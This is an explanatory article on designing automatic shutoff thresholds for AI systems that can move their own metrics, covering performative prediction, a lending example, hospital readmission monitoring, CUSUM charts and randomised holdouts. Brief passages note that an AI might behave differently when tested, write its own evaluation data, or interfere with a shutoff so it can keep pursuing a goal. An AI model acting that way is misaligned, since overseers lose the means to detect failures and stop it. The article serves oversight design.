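# Automatic shutoff thresholds for AI systems that can influence their own metrics

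## What an automatic shutoff threshold is, and how a system can move its own readings

An automatic shutoff threshold is a rule, fixed in advance, that stops, pauses or retires a system when a measured quantity crosses a set value. Engineers have long built such rules into machines, and stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far in a day. A hospital might withdraw an artificial intelligence (AI) risk score if its accuracy drops below a set level, and a developer might stop training a model if tests show it has a dangerous ability.

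Unlike a boiler with a pressure gauge, an AI system can change the data used to measure it. For example, a credit model affects which loans go bad, and the lender then judges the model on those same loans. As a result, the reading can stay normal while harm grows, or it can trigger an alarm when the system is working.

### The parts of a shutoff rule

A complete shutoff rule has five parts. For a lender that uses a model to predict defaults, they might be:

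- a metric, the quantity on which the rule depends: the average squared error of the model's predictions;
- a threshold: 8, in whatever units the metric has;
- a data source: the lender's own repayment records for the latest batch of loans;
- an action: human loan officers take over all new applications;
- a restart condition: the head of risk may switch the model back on once a retrained version brings the error below 8.

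The threshold is the easiest part to write down. The data source matters at least as much, because a reading may differ from the true value. The restart condition matters too, and the one in the lender's rule above contains a serious mistake, shown in the worked example below.

Automatic shutoff thresholds for AI are often called "tripwires". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in *Superintelligence* (2014) for mechanisms that automatically detect and react to an advanced AI's attempts to escape its limits, and it has since spread to company policy. A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, applied it to levels of dangerous ability at which an AI developer would have to act. It suggested pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that a developer could in principle run. One example is a test of whether a model can walk an amateur through a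 safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Such a test is expensive, but it comes close to measuring the dangerous ability itself, whereas most evaluations at the time used much easier tasks. Developers can be reassured when a model fails an easy test, but if it passes, they can't tell whether the threshold is near.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers shutoff in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that it is now revising. In *AI RMF Core* (2023), NIST asks organisations to have mechanisms and designated people to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes do not fit their intended use. It also asks for procedures to decommission systems safely and without adding to the risks, and for monitoring plans that cover appeal and override, incident response and recovery.

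NIST's companion guidance, the *Manage* pages, lists situations that may call for deactivation, including risks above the organisation's tolerance threshold, fixes beyond its capacity, and an impending risk that nobody can reduce in time. NIST suggests that organisations review their incident thresholds regularly, keep a backup system ready, preserve materials for later investigation and look for the root cause. It also suggests that they set criteria for redeployment and retire components that cannot meet them. The guidance covers deactivation and restart in some detail, but each organisation has to choose its own numerical thresholds. NIST also asks organisations to check whether their metrics work and to document the risks they cannot measure. Those two requests are probably the hardest to meet for a system that can move its own readings.

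### False alarms and detection delay

A false alarm is a shutoff of a system working within its limits. Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between a failure and the alarm. Because readings are noisy, any usable threshold produces some false alarms and some delay, and moving it to reduce one increases the other.

Suppose a daily reading averages 10 while the system works and 12 after it fails. In both states the readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each day's reading is independent of the last. The operator stops the system the first time a reading exceeds the threshold.

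| Threshold | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait for the alarm after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44 days | 2 days |
| 13 | 741 days | 6 days |
| 14 | about 86 years | 44 days |

The best row depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false alarm every six weeks may be acceptable if a failure can kill someone within days, but it may not be if every shutoff takes a useful service away from thousands of people. Better statistics can ease this trade-off but do not remove it. For example, a CUSUM, which adds up deviations from a target over time, detects small lasting shifts sooner than a check on single readings.

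The table assumes that failure moves the reading. If the failure also changes the data so that readings keep varying around 10, the alarm comes no sooner than a false alarm would, after an average of 741 days at a threshold of 13. Lowering the threshold to 12 cuts the average wait to 44 days, but a healthy system would set off the alarm just as often, so the alarm no longer helps show whether the system has failed.

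### Performative prediction

The best-developed theory of systems that change their own data is about performative prediction, which is prediction that changes the outcomes or the population it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the subject into machine learning, but economists had argued about it for decades. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast with enough authority would change the economic activity it described.

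In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and let R be the function from each forecast to the outcome it produces. If R is continuous, its graph runs unbroken from the left edge of a unit square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes. This guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but not that the outcome is good, which is most of the problem for shutoff rules.

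Machine learning needs a few more definitions. A model has adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ (theta). A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on a data point z. Ordinary training takes the data as given and looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model: D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises once people use model θ. If Risk(θ, D) stands for the average loss of model θ on data from a distribution D, then:

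- the performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ));
- a stable point is a model that has the lowest average loss of all models on the data that its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged;
- an optimal point is a model with the lowest performative risk, so that no other model would do better on the data that the other model's use would produce.

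A team can check stability by retraining the model on current data and seeing whether it changes. Checking optimality is much harder, because the current data reflect the effects of only one model, and the team would have to know what data would result from using each of the other possible models.

Many organisations deal with shifting data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the data that follow, fit a new model to those data, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles on a single stable point if

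ε < γ/β.

Epsilon (ε) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of data moves by at most ε, measured by the average distance that data points have to travel to turn one distribution into the other (the Wasserstein-1 distance). Gamma (γ) is the strong convexity of the loss, a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. Beta (β) is the smoothness of the loss in the data. When a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β.

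A change of one unit in the model moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. Because the loss curves at a rate of at least γ, the best-fitting model then moves by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable point to at most that fraction of its previous value. If the data respond too strongly, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any one of the three assumptions fails. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that reusing data from earlier rounds of retraining makes it possible to reach a stable point for a broader class of problems.

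Retraining can converge on a poor model, even though that model has stopped changing and fits its data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there are always consistent with the model, even if a much better model exists. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a problem's only stable point can be the model with the highest performative risk. This can happen when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, which is inside the range where retraining converges.

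For example, let θ be a number between −1 and 1, let the loss be θ²/2 − θz, and let z average 0.75θ once the model is in use. Here γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.75. The best fit to the current data is the current average of z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and moves it towards 0. But the performative risk is θ²/2 − 0.75θ², or −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Each retraining therefore increases the performative risk, even though it finds the best fit to the current data.

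### A worked example

The lender from earlier, with invented numbers, shows what this means for a shutoff rule. Before the lender used any model, 10% of borrowers defaulted. Its model is now a single number, θ, which predicts the percentage of borrowers in each batch who will default. The lender charges more interest when the prediction is higher, and some borrowers who could have managed the old rate cannot manage the new one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as one of its guiding examples. Each extra percentage point of predicted defaults causes half a point of real ones, so defaults average 10 + 0.5θ. Batches vary around that average with a variance of 4, and no model can predict this variation.

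The first model, fitted to the old data, predicts 10. Once the lender uses it, defaults average 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. The lender sees that the prediction was too low and retrains the model on the new data, so it now predicts 15. Defaults rise to 17.5, the lender retrains again, and so on.

| Round | Prediction θ | Average defaults (%) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 29 |
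| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 10.25 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 5.56 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.375 | 4.39 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 | 4 |

The error in each row is the squared gap between prediction and average, plus 4 from noise. In round 1, it is 5² + 4 = 29. With half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the distance from 20 halves every round, in line with the theorem. Defaults would have stayed at 10 without the model's influence, but they end up averaging 20, the model predicts 20, and the only error left is noise.

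The lender's shutoff rule has a threshold of 8. It stops the model in rounds 1 and 2, and the lender retrains the model each time. In round 3 the error is 5.56, which satisfies the restart condition, and after that the rule fires only by chance. The last real alarm comes when defaults average 17.5%, and there are no more as defaults rise to 20%. The measurement is correct and the model is accurate, but the lender has chosen a metric that improves as the harm grows, and has made improvement in that metric the test for switching the model back on.

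Looking for the optimal point instead of the stable one would not help. The performative risk here is (10 − 0.5θ)² + 4, which is lowest at θ = 20, so the two points are the same in this example. Both are defined by prediction error, not by the number of defaults.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering performative risk. Learning fits the model better to current conditions, while steering moves conditions to where the model does well. Suppose the lender changes its prediction from 10 to 20 while defaults average 15. On current data, both predictions miss by 5. The new model's error disappears only after deployment, when defaults rise to 20. All of the improvement comes from steering, but nobody could tell that from an error reading taken afterwards.

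If predictions help prevent the outcome, an error-based rule can make the opposite mistake and shut off a useful model. Suppose 20% of patients would return to hospital without any model, and each predicted percentage point prompts enough extra care to prevent half a point of returns. A prediction of θ% then leads to an average return rate of (20 − 0.5θ)%. A model that predicts 20% halves returns to 10%, but its squared error is 100 plus noise, so the rule shuts it off. Retraining would reduce the error enough to avoid a shutoff, but predictions and returns would both settle at about 13.3%, because lower predictions prompt less extra care.

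A better rule for the lender would track defaults themselves and compare them with a baseline. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that organisations should judge a model by its effects, against an explicit baseline of what they did before, because nobody can observe a world without the model once it is in use. In the example, that baseline is 10%, and a rule that stops the model when average defaults exceed 12% would fire in round 1 and keep firing.

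But baselines go out of date. If defaults rise from 10% to 15% during a recession, the same rule treats the increase as the model's effect. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on the subject, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) distinguish shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from shifts the model itself causes. A single series of readings is usually not enough to tell them apart. In principle, the lender can do so with a randomised holdout, by choosing some borrowers at random, setting their interest without the model, and comparing the two groups over the same months. The lender gives up any benefit of using the model for the holdout group, but learns whether the model is beneficial.

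The theory also assumes that D(θ) depends only on the current model, so in the example defaults jump to their new average as soon as the lender deploys a new one. Real borrowers take months or years to default, so a rule tied to defaults would fire later than the table suggests, and the lender might retrain several times before the first bad loans appear.

### Five routes of influence

The lender's model moves its readings by changing what happens to borrowers. A system can also influence its metric in other ways, and they call for different remedies:

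- Changing outcomes: a high predicted risk raises a borrower's interest, and the higher payments cause a default.
- Choosing which outcomes anyone sees: a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid (the problem of selective labels).
- Changing the people measured: a recommender shifts its users' tastes, or drives some users away, before anyone asks how satisfied they are.
- Producing or handling the evaluation data: an AI agent writes the logs or grades the answers that its operators use to judge it.
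- Behaving differently when tested: a system keeps within its limits during an evaluation and exceeds them in ordinary use.

Several of these correspond to feedback loops that Fybish and Susnjak catalogue. In an outcome loop, the decision alters the result that later training uses. In a model loop, earlier predictions determine which cases enter the data. In a sampling loop, some groups shrink from round to round and may vanish from the training data. One deployment can contain more than one loop. De Unánue and Sobrino give the example of a prosecutor's office that ranks cases by a score. The ranking determines which witnesses the office interviews and which evidence it analyses, so it affects both how cases turn out and what anyone learns about them.

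The routes also differ in what is wrong with the records. When a model changes outcomes, the records can be accurate but lack what would have happened otherwise. Selective labels leave accurate records with gaps, which statisticians can sometimes correct for by giving more weight to the kinds of case that rarely appear (inverse propensity weighting). If the system handles its own evaluation data, the records may be false. If it behaves differently when tested, the records are accurate for the test but misleading about how the system behaves elsewhere. More data of the same kind would not fix any of these problems.

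### Influence without intent, and Goodhart's law

Most of this influence requires no intent. A printed table of the same interest rates would push borrowers into default just as the lender's model does. Even the kinds of influence that sound like cheating can happen by accident. A logging fault may drop the records of failed cases, or a test may contain easier problems than real use does.

Strategic behaviour is different, because someone or something adjusts its conduct to the measurement. The people whom the system scores may do this. Fybish and Susnjak describe a patient who learns that "high-risk" patients get extra follow-up care and exaggerates symptoms to qualify. An operator who loses money whenever the system is off may also do it. So may the AI system, if its training has rewarded high scores however it got them, or if it pursues a goal that it could not achieve after a shutdown.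 In that last case the shutoff is as vulnerable as the metric, since a system capable enough to cross a capability threshold may also be able to interfere with it.

The difference matters when designing the rule. Borrowers default under high interest whether the threshold is 8 or 12, so the lender can measure that effect once and allow for it. A strategic response depends on the rule itself, so if the operator moves the threshold, the behaviour changes too, and a correction based on last year's data may no longer apply.

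Goodhart's law, from economics, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the examples of borrowers who change their finances to get a better result from a credit model, and a family that buys books because a model treats the number of books at home as a sign of a promising student, even though the books may only raise the prediction without helping the student.

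Kehrenberg and colleagues warn against equating performative prediction with Goodhart's law. In their counterexample, a navigation app sends drivers leaving a concert down the same quick side road until it jams. The prediction fails because drivers believed it, even though nobody was trying to manipulate anything.

The lender's example shows both effects, and a ban on manipulation would have prevented neither. The first rise in defaults, from 10% to 15%, is due to performativity alone. The lender set interest rates using an honest estimate, and those rates caused more borrowers to default. The later rise to 20% comes from retraining, which makes low error the target, and as the error falls it becomes a worse measure of the harm.

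## A hospital readmission model whose warnings change the outcomes

The lender's model in the previous section caused the defaults it predicted, whereas hospitals usually predict bad outcomes in order to prevent them. Many US hospitals have models that estimate a patient's risk of an unplanned return within 30 days of going home, partly because a federal programme cuts payments to hospitals with too many such returns. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) use a hypothetical model of this kind as a case study in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. Several of the team work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

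In their set-up, a clinician sees the predicted risk of readmission when a patient is about to leave, then either schedules a follow-up appointment for five days later or sends the patient home without one. If clinicians trust the model, most patients with a high predicted risk get the appointment, and some of the predicted readmissions never happen. This kind of performative prediction is intended, but it spoils the data that a shutoff rule would use.

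### Why a good model looks like a failing one

Suppose the hospital approved the model on two measures. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are readmitted, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who are not. Both refer here to what would happen without follow-up, because clinicians need to know that risk when deciding whether to schedule it.

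If the model flags 1,000 patients and 40% of them would return without follow-up, its true positive predictive value (PPV) is 40%. Follow-up halves the risk to 20%, and 900 of the patients get it. The hospital records 180 returns among those 900 and 40 among the other 100. That is 220 in total, so the measured PPV is 22%. A rule that requires a PPV of at least 35% therefore shuts the model off, even though its warnings are as accurate as when the hospital approved it and have helped prevent 180 returns.

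The measured NPV errs in the other direction. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unflagged patients would return without follow-up, for a true NPV of 90%. Clinicians schedule appointments for 200 who look frail, and who account for 50 of the expected returns. Follow-up prevents 25 of those, so the hospital counts 75 returns and measures an NPV of 92.5%. Counting only the 800 patients without follow-up raises the measured NPV further, to 93.75%, because that group excludes the patients who looked frail. If the model later gets worse and misses 50% more patients, the true NPV falls to 85% but the measured NPV falls only to about 88.8%, so a shutoff rule with a threshold of 88% does not fire.

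The hospital could lower its PPV threshold to 20% to account for the effect of follow-up. But the measured PPV depends on the clinicians as well as the model. Suppose the model degrades until only 30% of flagged patients would return without follow-up, and clinicians who no longer trust it schedule appointments for only half of them. The measured PPV is then 22.5%, slightly higher than before.

The error also may not always go in the same direction. Feng and colleagues list several other ways such a model can affect its own data. One is that emergency department doctors may be more willing to readmit a patient the model has already marked as high-risk, which would raise the observed PPV.

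### Weighting the patients who went without follow-up

The hospital can use the 100 flagged patients without follow-up to estimate the readmission rate if no flagged patient received it. Forty of the 100 return. If each flagged patient had a one in ten chance of going without follow-up, each of these 100 represents ten flagged patients, and the estimate for the whole group is 40 × 10 / 1,000, or 40%. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, weights each observed case by one divided by its probability of being observed. The probabilities usually differ between patients. If clinicians follow up 95% of flagged patients who live alone and 80% of the rest, a patient without follow-up gets a weight of 20 if they live alone and 5 otherwise.

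The estimate is right on average but noisy. With 100 patients, its standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. Even if the model were working properly, the estimate would fall below the 35% threshold by chance in roughly one batch out of six.

Weighting also depends on two assumptions. One is conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients who look the same in the records, the decision to follow up is unrelated to what would happen without follow-up. Suppose clinicians skip the appointment when a relative has promised to look after the patient, but don't record this. If, as a result, only 25% of the 100 untreated patients return, the weighted reading is 25% and the rule shuts off the good model after all. The hospital cannot check this assumption from its own records.

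Positivity means every kind of patient has some chance of getting follow-up and some chance of not getting it. The table shows the same 1,000 flagged patients at different levels of follow-up.

| Flagged patients who get follow-up | Observed PPV | Patients without follow-up | Standard error of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 90% | 22% | 100 | 4.9 points |
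| 99% | 20.2% | 10 | 15.5 points |
| 100% | 20% | 0 | no estimate |

Feng and colleagues point out that violations of positivity become more likely as the model becomes more accurate. A model would be easiest to monitor if everyone ignored it, because its warnings wouldn't change the outcomes. But clinicians have good reason to follow an accurate model, and once they all do, nobody can tell from the hospital's data whether it is still accurate.

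A hospital can satisfy both assumptions by randomising follow-up with probabilities it chooses. These can favour the care that the model recommends, as long as none is 0 or 1. Without randomisation, the hospital has to estimate the probabilities from what clinicians do. Monitoring then starts late, because the hospital first has to learn clinicians' habits while they use the model after launch. It also has to keep checking whether those habits have changed.

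### The running sum and its control limit

Instead of judging each batch separately, Feng and colleagues use variants of the CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For the PPV of patients without follow-up, the hospital would proceed as follows:

1. For each flagged patient, add the threshold, 0.35, to a running sum.
2. If the patient went without follow-up and returned, subtract that patient's weight, which is 10 in the example.
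3. Whenever the sum falls below zero, start again from zero.
4. Stop the model if the sum exceeds a control limit.

In symbols, with the sum running over flagged patients,

C(t) = max over τ of Σ (c − Rᵢ/pᵢ), for i from τ to t.

Here c is the threshold, Rᵢ is 1 if patient i went without follow-up and returned and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the patient's probability of going without follow-up. Taking the maximum over all starting points τ has nearly the same effect as restarting from zero. This is needed because nobody knows in advance when a failure will begin, and otherwise the evidence from a long healthy period would offset the early evidence of a later failure.

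On average, each flagged patient changes the sum by 0.35 minus the true PPV. While the PPV is 40%, the sum drifts down by 0.05 per patient and keeps returning to zero. If the PPV drops to 25%, the sum climbs by an average of 0.10 per patient, but unevenly, because most patients add 0.35 and a few subtract 9.65. With one flagged patient in ten going without follow-up, the drift takes roughly 1,000 patients to reach twice the size of the accumulated noise. If half went without, it would take about 175. But for every 1,000 flagged patients, 400 more would then go without follow-up, which would cause about 80 extra returns while the model is working properly.

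A computer sets the control limit by simulation. It generates thousands of histories in which the model is only just acceptable, calculates the running sum for each, and sets the limit at each check so that a fixed small share of the original histories cross it. For example, to keep the chance of a false alarm at 10% over 80 checks, it can allow 0.125% of them to cross at each check. Of 8,000 simulated histories, ten would cross at the first check and drop out, ten more at the second, and so on until 800 had crossed. The limit can change from check to check, and the hospital knows its false alarm rate before it starts, as long as the simulated histories resemble real ones.

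### Three criteria and a simulation

A hospital also has to decide what counts as failure. Feng and colleagues compare three criteria:

1. The average PPV and NPV stay above set thresholds.
2. The PPV and NPV stay above set thresholds in each of several chosen subgroups.
3. The predicted risks are not over-confident for any kind of patient, beyond a small tolerance. A prediction is over-confident if it is further towards 0% or 100% than the true risk, such as a prediction of 80% for patients of whom 70% return.

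A threshold on average performance is the easiest to explain to a hospital board, but a model can fail one group badly without changing the average much. Subgroup thresholds can catch that, though the hospital needs more data to set them and has to allow for the extra false alarms that come with more tests.

Criterion 3 avoids much of the trouble with follow-up. The model in the case study predicts each patient's risk with and without follow-up, and the monitor compares the patient's outcome with the prediction for the care they received. For example, if a patient's predicted risk is 40% without follow-up and 20% with it, and they get the appointment, the monitor uses the 20% prediction. This method needs no weights, so it can control false alarms without positivity. It still needs conditional exchangeability unless the hospital randomises follow-up. The drawbacks are that the resulting number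 is not a familiar measure of performance, and that an alarm may only mean that the model was never well calibrated in some small group.

To compare the criteria, Feng and colleagues simulated patients, trained a model on 5,000 of them, and monitored it over 4,000 time points with a 10% limit on false alarms. At time point 500, they changed the patients' true risks. They tested twelve settings, varying whether the change affected risks with follow-up or without it, whether it was 10 or 20 percentage points, and whether it applied to everyone, a subgroup the monitor was watching, or a subgroup it was not watching. In the observational version, clinicians followed the model closely. If it predicted that follow-up would lower a patient's risk by 50 percentage points, the patient had about a 95% chance of getting an appointment, compared with 73% in the randomised version.

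The naive monitor, which ignored the effect of follow-up, detected the change fastest when risks changed for everybody, but only because the observed PPV had already dropped when the model went into use. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the methods that corrected for follow-up, criterion 3 was consistently the most likely to detect the change, and its margin tended to be larger when the change was small or affected few patients. Randomisation helped detection when the risks with follow-up changed, but slowed it when the risks without follow-up changed. The slowdown occurred because more of the simulated patients went without follow-up under the clinicians' own choices than under randomisation, so the observational data included more of the relevant cases.

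Feng and colleagues conclude that criterion 3 with ordinary observational data is a reasonable choice for this model, which is good news for hospitals that cannot randomise. But the simulation favoured criterion 3. Every simulated change moved the true risks towards 50%, which makes predictions over-confident, and criterion 3 tests for over-confidence. If the true risks had moved towards 0% or 100% instead, the predictions would have been too cautious and criterion 3 would not have detected the problem. In another respect, the simulation favoured the competing observational methods that use weights, because they used nearly perfect information about the clinicians' habits, which no real hospital has.

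*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from much of the same team, applies a simpler method to real records. The method monitors only untreated patients and checks whether a given predicted risk still corresponds to the same observed rate. It works if conditional exchangeability holds. It also works if clinicians' unrecorded reasons for treating patients distort the untreated group by a constant amount, because a constant error cancels out when the hospital looks for change.

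The team tested the CUSUM on a model that predicted nausea after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients at a San Francisco hospital. They trained the model on data up to May 2019, left it unchanged, and replayed the following months as if it had been in use. With a false alarm rate of 20%, the CUSUM raised an alarm in late 2020. The sum had begun to climb that May, so the delay was probably about half a year. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The alarm could not show which change was responsible, so a hospital would have had to investigate before deciding what to do.

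In simulations for the same paper, clinicians' trust had little effect on the delay when risks changed similarly for low-risk and high-risk patients, but over-trust lengthened it substantially when the change was concentrated among high-risk patients. Clinicians were treating almost everyone above 50% predicted risk, so the patients for whom the model had failed were mostly missing from the data.

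### Harmful models that keep their accuracy

The readmission model looks worse than it is because its warnings help prevent the readmissions it predicts, whereas other clinical predictions help cause the outcomes they predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a model that rations ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, by excluding patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the model puts patients with stem-cell transplants in that group, such patients no longer get ECMO and more of them die. The treatment may later improve enough to save them, but the hospital's data would not show it.

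*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account. Its main example is a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone and wants to spare some patients the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit.

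Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Sixty of the patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months whether or not they get radiotherapy. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues measure accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. Before the new policy, when patients with fast-growing tumours get radiotherapy, the AUC is 0.60. Afterwards, when they don't, 20 more patients die and the AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates differ more. A shutoff rule that required an AUC of at least 0.6 would be further from being triggered.

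Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen without unusual treatment effects. In their simplest setting, the model divides patients into two groups, and either everyone or no one was treated before its introduction. A change in the AUC can then mean benefit or harm, depending on the old policy and on whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. If a hospital that followed up no one starts to follow up high-risk patients, a falling AUC is a sign that follow-up works and a rising one is a sign of harm. For the cancer centre, which used to treat everyone, the rising AUC was a sign of harm.

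Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, is no better as a test of benefit. The centre's model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 20% survived, so a calibration check would have flagged it. The same check would have flagged the readmission model, which predicted a 40% readmission rate when the actual rate was 22%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that is well calibrated on historical data stays well calibrated in use only if it changes no one's treatment or changes it where the treatment has no effect. A model can therefore lose calibration whether it helps patients or harms them.

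*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. That might help where such patients exist, but there are none if doctors withdraw treatment from everyone with a poor prognosis. This is the same positivity problem as in the readmission model, except that the outcome is death.

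### Withholding the score from some patients

Randomising follow-up lets a hospital measure the model's accuracy, but the hospital has to randomise access to the model to find out whether it helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers see the predictions and others do not. A randomised holdout that continues after launch could provide the same comparison for a shutoff rule, which would turn the model off if patients did no better with it than without it.

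The number of patients needed depends on the size of the effect. If the model cuts readmissions among flagged patients from 40% to 22%, about 100 patients in each group would usually be enough to show it. For the customary 80% chance of detecting a cut from 22% to 20%, the hospital would need about 6,500 in each group.

Holdouts also supply clean data for retraining. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) works out the best size for that purpose. Each patient in the holdout loses the benefit of the score, an average loss of d. A model trained on n held-out patients makes errors that cause an average loss of about a/n for each other patient. For a population of N, the total loss is roughly dn + aN/n. This is lowest at n = √(aN/d), so a population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large.

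Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Using synthetic data in place of the original records, they estimated that the best holdout for 400,000 pregnancies over five years was 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or about 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313. The expected number of cases was almost the same, 8,172 against 8,164, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. They advise erring on the large side, because expected cases can rise faster when the holdout is too small.

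They also argue that refusing to use a holdout is often the less ethical choice, since it exposes the whole population to the errors of a badly updated score. The argument is sound for the population as a whole, but patients in the holdout go without the score's benefits. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine what that means for individuals in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Randomised trials are normally justified by equipoise, real doubt in the medical community about which treatment is better. That justification doesn't apply to a holdout for a model that already works. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices but gives a sample unlike the population. Choosing whole hospitals or regions at random treats neighbours alike but means that care differs from place to place.

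A holdout is often hardest to justify for the models whose failure would do the most harm. SPARRA, a Scottish score that family doctors can see, estimates the risk of an emergency admission in the next year. Chislett and colleagues think a holdout for SPARRA would probably do little harm, because doctors have time and many other sources of information. The Epic Sepsis Model checks every 15 minutes whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis, which can kill quickly. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout for this model a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent. A 30-day readmission score seems closer to SPARRA, although a missed follow-up can matter within days.

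A hospital can withhold fewer alerts by reusing an old trial. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows when data from one randomised trial can be used to judge a later version of the model, which is directly relevant to the restart condition of a shutoff rule. Suppose the trial tested a model that raised an alert above a risk score of 60. If a retrained version uses the same score, is more reliable and raises alerts only above 70, the trial includes patients above 70 who had alerts and patients below 70 who did not. The hospital can then calculate a lower limit on how well patients would do, assuming that clinicians don't respond worse to the same alert when the model is more reliable. If the new version raises alerts above 50, no one in the trial with a score between 50 and 60 received an alert, so the hospital can conclude very little about the effect on those patients. Chen and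 Oberst recommend testing at least two models in the original trial, which also lets the hospital check some of the assumptions.

### Monitoring in practice

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a plan for monitoring after release in only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA. But the FDA's guidance on medical software emphasises continuing evaluation with statistically valid data from real use. To meet this, Dolin and colleagues propose formal tests of whether performance has dropped by more than a set amount, with a known rate of false alarms.

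That would improve on occasional manual checks, but it does not solve the problem in this section. With 1,000 flagged patients, an observed PPV of 22% has a standard error of 1.3 points. A valid test would show almost beyond doubt that the observed PPV had dropped from 40%, and the hospital would shut off a good model with more confidence than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues make a similar complaint about regulators. The FDA's principles for machine learning practice (2021) and for planned changes to models (2023) call for monitoring after release, as does a European Medicines Agency paper, but the monitoring they describe is mostly of predictive performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to mainly monitor changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes.

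Newer systems based on language models add another difficulty because they may also produce the metric. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions at clinics run by the health provider Penda and marks them green, yellow or red. Penda's main indicator was the "left in red" rate, which tracks red alerts that clinicians leave unresolved. The rate falls when clinicians correct their mistakes, but it would also fall if an update made the tool miss more of them. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good. That review helps guard against needless alerts, but to find missed mistakes, staff would also have to check visits without a red alert.

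*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI judges, which are models that grade another model's output. One example is an AI scribe that writes up a consultation but leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Across eight designs, judges did little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. If a hospital keeps whichever version of the scribe gets the best grades, such omissions can become more common while the grades improve. In one audit of commercial scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%, so a threshold set for one version of a judge may be meaningless for the next.

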